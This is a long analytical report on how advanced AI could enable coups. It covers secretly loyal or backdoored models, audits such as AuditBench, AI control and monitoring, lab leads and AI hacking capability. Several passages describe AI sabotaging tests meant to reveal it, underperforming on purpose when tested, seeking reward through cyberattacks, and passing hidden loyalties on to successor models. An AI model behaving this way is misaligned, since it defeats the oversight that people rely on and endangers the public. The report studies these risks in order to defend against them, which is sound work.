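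A ruler whose AI maintained itself could still depend on a foreign supplier that could switch off the computers. Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the UAE's flagship data centre in Abu Dhabi. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off access, when an export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the end of the month. But this dependence protects only countries without leading AI companies of their own, and Forethought is most worried about a coup in a country at the frontier of AI development.

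### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also refuse orders, as they can. Forethought recommends a rule that AI should follow the law, which would bar it from taking part in a military coup or an illegal cyberattack. Developers would write the rule into the model spec, a document that describes how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow it. Contracts with governments would contain similar limits.

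Because some steps towards a coup are legal, Forethought adds narrower rules. AI should refuse to help anyone get around an AI developer's security, and government AI shouldn't serve a party's interests. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a judge could veto them. This would restore a small version of Singh's coordination problem, though a plotter could win over a few officials more easily than an army.

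Enforcing these rules is difficult. Users can still trick AI systems into breaking them, and a military leader could use AI to craft a legal justification good enough to get other AI systems to support a coup. Much of the preparation for a coup would also look innocent, since lobbying is legal and flaws in computer systems must be found before they can be fixed. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review them for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. It also warns against excessive caution, because rules that make AI less useful are easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

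A supplier can change what an AI refuses far more easily than a government can change the conscience of its staff. In a minor incident in 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. That was presumably the right outcome for a public-health agency, but law-following AI would prevent a coup only if the plotters couldn't have it retrained.

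### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Whether an AI company can hold its own government to limits became a practical question in 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

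On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

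*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) had set out Anthropic's position the day before. In it, Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he argued that current AI was too unreliable for them, and that without proper oversight they couldn't be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops. He also objected that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

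Hegseth answered that the department must have Claude for every lawful purpose, and that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. He and Trump insisted that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, added in a memo that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said that the company's leaders had told a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's side on grounds of accountability, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

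The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply-chain statute. It also held that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found "ample support" for the label, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

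Neither side was arguing about a coup, but their positions are relevant to one. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives is serious here because company leaders are among the most likely plotters, but a ban on two uses doesn't give a company the power to command an army. The department's formula of "all lawful uses" excludes a coup, but it doesn't settle who decides what is lawful when a president insists that an order is legal.

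The restrictions were weaker than the argument over them might suggest, because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, enforce the limits technically or shut down a model once the department had it. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would be hard to remove because a government can't rewrite them on its own. The department failed to rewrite them, but it could punish Anthropic and turn to other vendors. Hegseth said there were many that had never raised such concerns. Contractual limits like these would constrain a determined government only if most of its possible suppliers insisted on them.

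Michael's memo also raised the opposite fear, that Claude was a "black box" in which its maker might have hidden biases or backdoors. The district court found that Anthropic could not access deployed models. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other AI models of its kind, but this does not explain how a buyer could tell whether any of them had a hidden loyalty.

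## Secret loyalties: AI trained to serve someone without others knowing

An army that buys AI can read the contract and the model spec, but neither will show a loyalty that somebody secretly trained into the system. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and the people who operate, audit or use it don't know. The paper calls this actor the principal, which could be a state, a company or a single executive.

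### Open loyalty, backdoors and misalignment

Singular loyalty is open, so journalists, judges and legislators can contest it before the robots are deployed. The chief executive of an AI company can't claim obedience as commander-in-chief, as a president can, so robots loyal to him would have to hide their loyalty. In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson points out that this exposes the company to a risk the president doesn't face, because someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and discover the plot.

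An ordinary backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. For example, a certain phrase might make a coding model write insecure code. Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales, the range of situations in which they affect the AI's behavior and the range of actions they can lead to. At the broad end of both, the AI looks for chances to help its principal in every situation and decides for itself what to do.

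In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider basic backdoors already feasible, but judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for sophisticated secret loyalties. That judgement may quickly be going out of date. By November, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which is part of what a secretly loyal AI would have to do.

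A secret loyalty is given to an AI on purpose, unlike misalignment, but the two can look the same from outside. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If it was unintended, it was not a secret loyalty, but a user could hardly have told that from the answers.

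### Four steps from a training run to an army

Forethought's argument that secret loyalties could lead to a coup comes down to four steps:

1. Someone instils the loyalty in an AI system without others noticing.
2. That system passes the loyalty on to later generations.
3. The loyalty survives testing.
4. The loyal systems reach institutions powerful enough to take over a state.

The first step needs technical skill, access to the training process and secrecy. In April 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent AI system, because the work was laborious and colleagues would probably notice. It considered an executive at a leading AI company the most likely culprit, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also try. An executive may be in charge of the security that a foreign adversary would have to get past.

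Automated AI research would remove much of the difficulty of training an AI to have a secret loyalty. In the story of the project director whose robots surround the White House, obedient AI researchers do all the work, so no human colleague has to take part or keep the secret.

This automation is well under way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they read very little of what the AI does. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week,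 of which people review about one in every one to two million.

Pistillo and colleagues are worried about misaligned AI, but the same lack of human review would also help someone trying to insert a secret loyalty. The plotter could still be caught, because AI monitors read far more than human colleagues did and automated work leaves logs. Forethought recommends training AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and keeping records of any request to do so. The plotter would then need to control the monitors as well as the AI researchers, which an executive might manage but a junior engineer probably couldn't.

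The second step is necessary because developers replace their models so quickly. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, would have gained its principal nothing of value, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to make use of it. On this view, a plotter would wait until AI could stage a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill, or instil the same loyalty in its successors. To instil that loyalty, an AI would need at least the engineering, security and research skills of a junior employee, and the ability to complete a research project. AI that leads a quarter of a company's research presumably has many of these abilities.

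It also has the opportunity, because AI models already help build their successors. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess the finished models. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned AI in such a position could make its successors misaligned too, while sabotaging the tests that would reveal the misalignment. A loyalty could pass down in the same way, and a human principal could help by checking each generation and repairing any failure. No one has shown a loyalty passing through several generations of frontier models, so this step rests on an argument about opportunity.

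### What audits have found

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) was the first well-known demonstration of the idea, showing that a hidden behaviour can persist through safety training. Later work found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect models with such behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) consider it an open question whether these probes would work on models trained more thoroughly to deceive.

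Since then, researchers have concentrated on testing the auditors. They plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether someone who doesn't know what it is can find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 game of this kind in which three out of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

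Treutlein and colleagues tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, and two were harmless. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. However, the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and the agent's summary and scores exposed only one. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two but left it out when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts.

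*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, using 56 models that had learned not to confess their hidden behaviours. Each model had one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, only one of which had to be right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which uses a second model to generate many varied prompts. That tool found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in the easiest groups of models, but helped little with the hardest. These success rates are averages over all 14 behaviours, and a loyalty that appears only in particular contexts is probably harder to find than flattery, which appears in ordinary answers.

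Newer methods do better when the auditor can work on the model itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. On a model from an auditing game, this comparison turned up words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which matched hidden biases about recipes and computer code. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it used. The researchers selected these from thirteen because they clearly displayed their hidden behaviour, so the result doesn't cover the faintest cases.

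On narrow secret loyalties themselves, Lamerton and Roger found that detection from outside was low and that checking the training data worked better.

Auditors also miss problems that no human is trying to hide. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied a model willing to carry out cyberattacks to score well on its tasks, and found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that anything was wrong. In an assessment of real cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing hadn't warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours, which is sensible, but a successful coup might leave nobody able to make such a fix afterwards.

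### Whether auditors can keep up

Auditors have some advantages over a plotter. A search for misalignment has to allow for almost any aim, but a secret loyalty serves a principal, and few people have both the means and the motive to plant one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper that Kwon and colleagues were summarising, suggests that defenders can use this by listing candidates and checking whether a model treats any of them differently from similar people.

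Auditors' chances of finding a secret loyalty also improve with time. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, thinks that defenders have structural advantages, and one is surely that a plotter has to pass every audit to stay hidden. If each audit has a 20% chance of finding a loyalty, the chance that ten independent audits all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But audits that use the same methods and have the same limited access will tend to miss the same things, so ten of them may find little more than one would.

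Forethought worries most that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. If automated research gave one company a large lead, perhaps nobody outside it would know how to hide or detect a secret loyalty. The company could audit itself, but the AI doing the audit might share the loyalty.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about this situation. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated older Llama 3.3 models, whereas Forethought's auditors would be using AI older than the system they examine. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before misaligned AI can scheme successfully on its own, because a large, organised research effort can prepare a deception far better than one model improvising. An audit that can catch an AI scheming on its own might therefore still miss a secret loyalty.

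Limited access is already a problem for outside researchers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public.

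More access to a model doesn't always produce better audits. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. When Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect when language models lie, the first access to the model's internals helped most, and deeper access added little. Even so, several of the most encouraging results depend on training data, an earlier version of the model or permission to fine-tune it, none of which an ordinary customer has.

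On present evidence, detection could keep pace as long as auditors can see the model's internals, training data, code and the history of changes to that code, and at least one independent group has AI of similar strength. Forethought wants auditors to have this access, which law or contract could secure. If a company refuses, Forethought would have internal teams do the deeper checks, but those teams may work for the executive they should suspect. The gap in AI strength is harder to fix, because no contract can give an auditor AI that only one company has.

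Banerjee and Aarne recommend a further defence, called AI control, that doesn't depend on finding the loyalty. It assumes that a model might be compromised and tries to detect and block harmful actions as they happen. Kwon and colleagues think robust monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, provided nobody has also compromised the monitor. Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control, like the other defences they review, as significantly underdeveloped.

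### The weakest link

The four steps form a chain inside the control premise, and their conditional probabilities multiply as those of the five premises do. Multiplying separate guesses for each step would give the wrong answer, because the same conditions help or hinder all four. Automated research makes the first two steps easier. A large lead for one company weakens the auditors and also makes it more likely that the army buys everything from that company. If two futures are equally likely, and each step has an 80% chance in one and a 20% chance in the other, then each step's average chance is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but the correct probability of all four steps is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 21%.

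The final step looks the weakest. General-purpose models already advise the armed forces, but commanding weapons is very different. Davidson doesn't expect a company's flagship model to control the robots and drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems from various contractors so that all of them ultimately answered to the same few people. Human engineers or other AI systems might review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign attempts to do the same thing. Davidson thinks this might be impossible. The principal would also need a way to give orders. Anthropic can't reach its models on the Department of War's networks, which wouldn't remove a loyalty trained in beforehand but would make it harder to use.

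But a plotter might not need to control many weapons. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A loyal AI adviser would also be much easier to put in place than a loyal army. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers all rely on the same AI for strategic advice, and it tells them all at once that a coup already has the military's support. On Singh's account of how coups succeed, that belief could be most of what the plotter needs, even if the soldiers are human.

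Forethought proposes buying military AI from several independent developers, so that no single principal could make all of it secretly loyal to them. The developers' tools have to be independent too, because if every developer used the same company's AI to design its products, a secret loyalty in that AI could still end up in all of those products.

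## Exclusive access to the most capable AI

Buying military AI from several developers helps only while several of them have AI of similar strength. If one company pulls far ahead, its leaders may not need to hide anything from the army's inspectors, because they could use the AI themselves to design weapons, break into military computers, or look for weak points in a constitution. Forethought argues that if everyone had such AI, people could still keep one another in check. The danger comes from the gap between what a few people can use and what everyone else can use.

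### Concentration between projects and within them

That gap could open if fewer organisations build the best AI. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expected the number of leading projects to shrink, partly because of cost. It cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres might cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving another customer is cheap, so the industry has many features of a natural monopoly.

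The first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the others. Or a government might merge AI projects to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Forethought thinks centralisation could create a lead of many years. A front-runner could extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

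Access could also narrow inside a project. In 2025, employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and the public got a more restricted version some months later. Forethought expects companies to keep the most dangerous abilities even from many of their own staff. Researchers need the best models to do their jobs, but they would lose that reason for access once AI did the research. A chief executive could still demand full, unmonitored access, arguing that it speeds up work or reduces legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security.

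The two kinds of concentration are most dangerous together. If a company is far ahead of its rivals but a thousand people use its best model, there are a thousand potential witnesses to a plot. If several companies are level and one person controls each, none of them can easily overpower the rest. Forethought still sees a serious risk in the second case, because courts and police forces might have no comparable AI, and the rivals would have to notice a plot and decide to stop it. A plot could be hard to notice because, when Forethought was writing, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a model secretly loyal to an executive could do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

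### What a three-month lead is worth

People usually measure one AI company's lead over another in months, but how much a month matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability three months after the leader. Capability here means time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete with some fixed reliability, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. If time horizons double every *d* months, the leader's is 2^(3/*d*) times the follower's.

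Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated a doubling time *d* for cybersecurity of 8 months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The last two rows below are hypothetical cases in which automated research makes progress five or ten times faster than the February estimate and the follower stays three months behind.

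| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.3 |
| February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 1.6 |
| Five times faster | 0.94 months | 9 |
| Ten times faster | 0.47 months | 83 |

At ten times the pace, AI would progress as much in three months as it did in thirty months before. If the follower's AI could manage a ten-hour task, the leader's could manage an 835-hour task, or nearly five months of full-time work, by a rough estimate. The gap would take three months to open fully, because the follower speeds up only when it reaches the point where the leader did.

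This depends heavily on the faster pace lasting. If new ideas became harder to find, or there weren't enough chips to test them, the acceleration might fade within weeks. The follower could also catch up by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing the model. An AI that can do tasks 83 times as long isn't 83 times as powerful, and the calculation doesn't show whether the leader's AI could break into a network that the follower's AI was defending.

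### Cotra's argument that a company could overpower nations

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) begins with defence. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and software developers already need AI to find flaws in their code before someone else's AI does. Cotra expects this need to spread to auditors, police forces and finally armies, until every country depends on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

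That is tolerable while defenders can get AI about as good as the attackers'. Cotra thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers has a good chance of quickly building AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other companies' AI would then be inadequate for defence, and people might have to rely on the leading company's AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI.

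The company could then sell its AI to the government. If the AI were loyal to the chief executive, the state would in effect be run by double agents, though auditors would have a chance to detect that loyalty. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Auditors would then have nothing to inspect, but the company would have to build the weapons as well as design them, which takes factories and time, and someone might notice.

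Cotra explicitly says that this argument depends on how fast AI improves after it matches human researchers. The argument doesn't work under the assumptions in the first two rows of the table, but it is hard to dismiss under those in the last row.

One remedy is to keep several companies' AI about equally capable, but this would be difficult, and Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, which raises the risk of AI takeover. Cotra is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone who wants it. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules.

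A reader called Linch commented on the article that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the AI is aligned to. That would give exclusive access to a president, who already commands an army, rather than to a chief executive.

### AI that stays inside the company

Cotra's second path requires a company to use its best AI without selling it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this "internal deployment", which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

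The argument that companies will increasingly keep their most capable AI to themselves is mainly economic. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If AI could do their work, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than the revenue from selling access. Selling access to a model also lets competitors use it. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to take the whole market has a reason to reserve its best systems for its own use and keep them secret.

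Stix and colleagues had only limited evidence that companies had begun keeping their most capable AI to themselves. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will release nothing before that. A six-month delay is fairly harmless at the 2022 pace of progress, but if progress were ten times faster, the same delay would put insiders ahead of the public by the equivalent of five years at the 2022 pace.

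Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. A company has commercial reasons to make a public product refuse dangerous requests, but refusals get in the way of its own researchers. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use internal models to gain economic and political power without outsiders noticing, and that this would disrupt democratic institutions, suddenly or gradually. They recommend rules on who may use internal models and for what, a board to oversee those decisions, and confidential reports to government on what the models can do. The company would keep its lead, but the government would know about it. This seems more achievable than Cotra's rule that companies must sell whatever models they use, though a government that learned of a huge lead might want it for itself.

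### Claude Mythos Preview and the gaps between labs in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was too good at hacking. The company gave access only to its own staff, a small set of customers and members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software to find and fix flaws in it before others could exploit them. Its members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorgan Chase and Google, a direct competitor. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

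Restricting the model was sensible, but it also let one company decide who could defend themselves with the strongest tool available. Cotra's rule on selling internal models would have prevented this, but it would also have put the tool on general sale before anyone had patched the flaws. Glasswing comes closer to Forethought's recommendation to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

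Anthropic's lead in hacking ended that same spring, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated expert-level tasks. The Institute concluded that such abilities come from general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, so any company that makes those improvements should gain these abilities too. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Governments can also narrow access, as the US did three days later with its export-control order against Anthropic.

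Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public got a system roughly as strong as Mythos but with less freedom to use it. Rival companies had caught up within weeks, but the gap between insiders and customers had narrowed much less.

General rankings also show labs catching up quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 points on an index of overall ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of that class had scored 30. At the end of September, though, only selected users could try the new one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a clear lead in November, scoring 65 on the same index. The same three companies lead as in April 2025, so the number of leading companies hasn't yet shrunk as Forethought expected.

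Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make exclusive access hardest to maintain. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of them are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a Claude model from February, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from the previous November.

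The Institute sees this gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A short gap mostly lowers the risk of a coup, since it limits how long anyone can have sole access to a given ability. But the Institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A shorter gap in months also means a smaller gap in ability only if progress hasn't sped up by as much.

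All these comparisons cover only models that someone outside the company could test. The leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between two companies' best models could be much larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones.

### How far AI hacking has come

Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, was the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2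 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The last two make the result less alarming, but the first makes it more relevant here, because an executive with unrestricted access would also be using the model without safeguards. A run costs $50, so an insider's advantage over a customer is permission to use the model this way, not money.

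Forethought's hacking route to a coup requires much more than breaking into company networks. Fully autonomous weapons would have to be in wide use, and the attacker would have to disable some and take over others at the same time. Armed forces haven't deployed such weapons nearly that widely. For now, a plotter with the best hacking AI could steal secrets, disrupt communications or shut down services at a critical moment. That might help a coup that already had soldiers behind it, but the plotter would still need the soldiers.

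### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The fast rows of the table hold only if automated research makes AI progress much faster, and the public evidence on this is confusing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were being automated with humans still involved. Decrypt reported that about 88% of the lab's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

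In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give two different accounts of recursive self-improvement. On the 25th, Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reported him saying that agents were planning and evaluating some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, but that recursive self-improvement was still some way off. Four days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

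Part of the conflict may come from different meanings of "recursive self-improvement". The News International uses the phrase for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which plainly happens already. It can also mean a loop that runs with little human help and keeps getting faster, and that may be what Kavukcuoglu considered some way off. Both articles are second-hand, so the October report deserves more weight on whether progress had accelerated. However, it predates the latest Gemini releases, and the answer could have changed in the months since.

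AI can do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If half the time spent producing a new model goes on training runs and experiments that AI can't shorten, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. With a three-month lag and the February doubling time, that would raise the leader's advantage from 1.6 times to about 2.4. So Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development in August doesn't by itself show that the company is anywhere near the bottom of the table. Cotra's scenario also requires AI to reduce the time spent on experiments, perhaps by needing fewer of them or by learning more from small ones.

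### What would count as a decisive lead

An AI lead is decisive for a plotter if they could use it to overcome the state and every rival's AI before any of them caught up. Nobody has demonstrated such a lead. Mythos Preview is the nearest case so far, and a competitor matched it within weeks.

A restricted model that stayed unmatched for a year would be much stronger evidence. So would a lab whose releases improved at an increasing rate while its computing power and staff grew at the usual rate, because that would suggest that AI was causing the acceleration. A company that stopped selling its best models even though it needed the revenue would be another warning sign. If Stix and colleagues are right, companies will do this once AI researchers are worth more to them than customers are.

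The same sources could also provide counterevidence. If AI took over most of the research at several labs and their progress barely sped up, the bottom rows of the table would look much less likely. If open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview on the usual schedule, that would show that even a large jump in capability can spread.

The most useful evidence would probably come from having a new model attack a network defended by a slightly older one, which the AI Security Institute's December result didn't include. If AI three or six months behind could usually hold off the newest attacker, a few months' lead would matter far less than Cotra fears, but if it usually failed, even today's gaps would be worrying. Outside evaluators would need access to the labs' internal models, with safeguards off, to run this test properly.

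## Whether anyone in a position to seize power would try

Even a decisive lead in AI threatens a government only if someone who holds it decides to use it to seize power. The attempt premise concerns how likely it is that someone in a small group that controls such AI would try. The three-step version of the argument leaves this premise implicit.

### Human motives and AI motives

Hundreds of people have tried to seize a state, so we don't need a theory to show that some people want to rule. The case for AI takeover, by contrast, depends on predicting what a new kind of system will want. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI far beyond human ability would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, but a sceptic can reject either claim.

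The attempt premise concerns the few people who would hold power over advanced AI, and most people with power never attempt a coup. It is hard to get evidence about what those few would do. A developer can put an AI model through thousands of simulated situations to see whether it grabs power, but nobody can do this with a president. Voters and company boards have to rely on a leader's past conduct, and the leader may never have had a real chance to take over.

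People also vary more than copies of an AI do. If one copy of a model is inclined to seek power, the others probably are too, since they share the same training, but one general's ambition is much weaker evidence about another's. The human premise therefore depends heavily on how many people get the chance to seize power and how having that chance affects them.

### How often people have tried

Coups are common worldwide, as the main datasets show.

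| Source | What it counts | Period | Attempts | Average per year | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Coups against a sitting leader | 1950–2010 | 457 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Cline Center | Coups on a broader definition, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 11 | 54% |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups under any regime | 1950–2022 | 147 | 2 | Not given |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 | 0.6 | Over 80% |

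Coup attempts are unevenly spread. Powell and Thyne found them in 94 states, but more than two-thirds of the attempts were in Africa and the Americas. Europe had only 12 in 61 years, of which four succeeded. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then became less frequent, but the current version of their data includes one in Niger on 29 August 2026.

LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* reports that over 90% of coups have happened under non-democratic governments. That is partly because so many countries were undemocratic during the Cold War, but established democracies do seem to be well protected. Forethought attributes this protection to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

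Chin and Wright, two political scientists who study authoritarian rule, report that a third of the 46 self-coup attempts in their data, or about 15, came in the most recent decade. If roughly 100 countries had elected leaders at any given time during that decade, about 1.5% of those leaders made an attempt each year, or 6% over a four-year term. Most of these countries were not long-established democracies, so the figure is probably too high for a country like the United States.

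It shouldn't be zero, though. In *South Korea*, a post on a personal blog, Ben mentions two thresholds beyond which political scientists had thought a democracy might not fall: Argentina's national income in 1975, and two decades of democratic rule. South Korea was far past both when President Yoon declared martial law in 2024. Chin and Wright say self-coups don't typically happen in long-established democracies, but their list of attempts includes Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 US election. The Cline Center classifies the assault on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted auto-coup, or self-coup. Both efforts failed, but the attempt premise requires only that someone try.

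### Which record applies to whom

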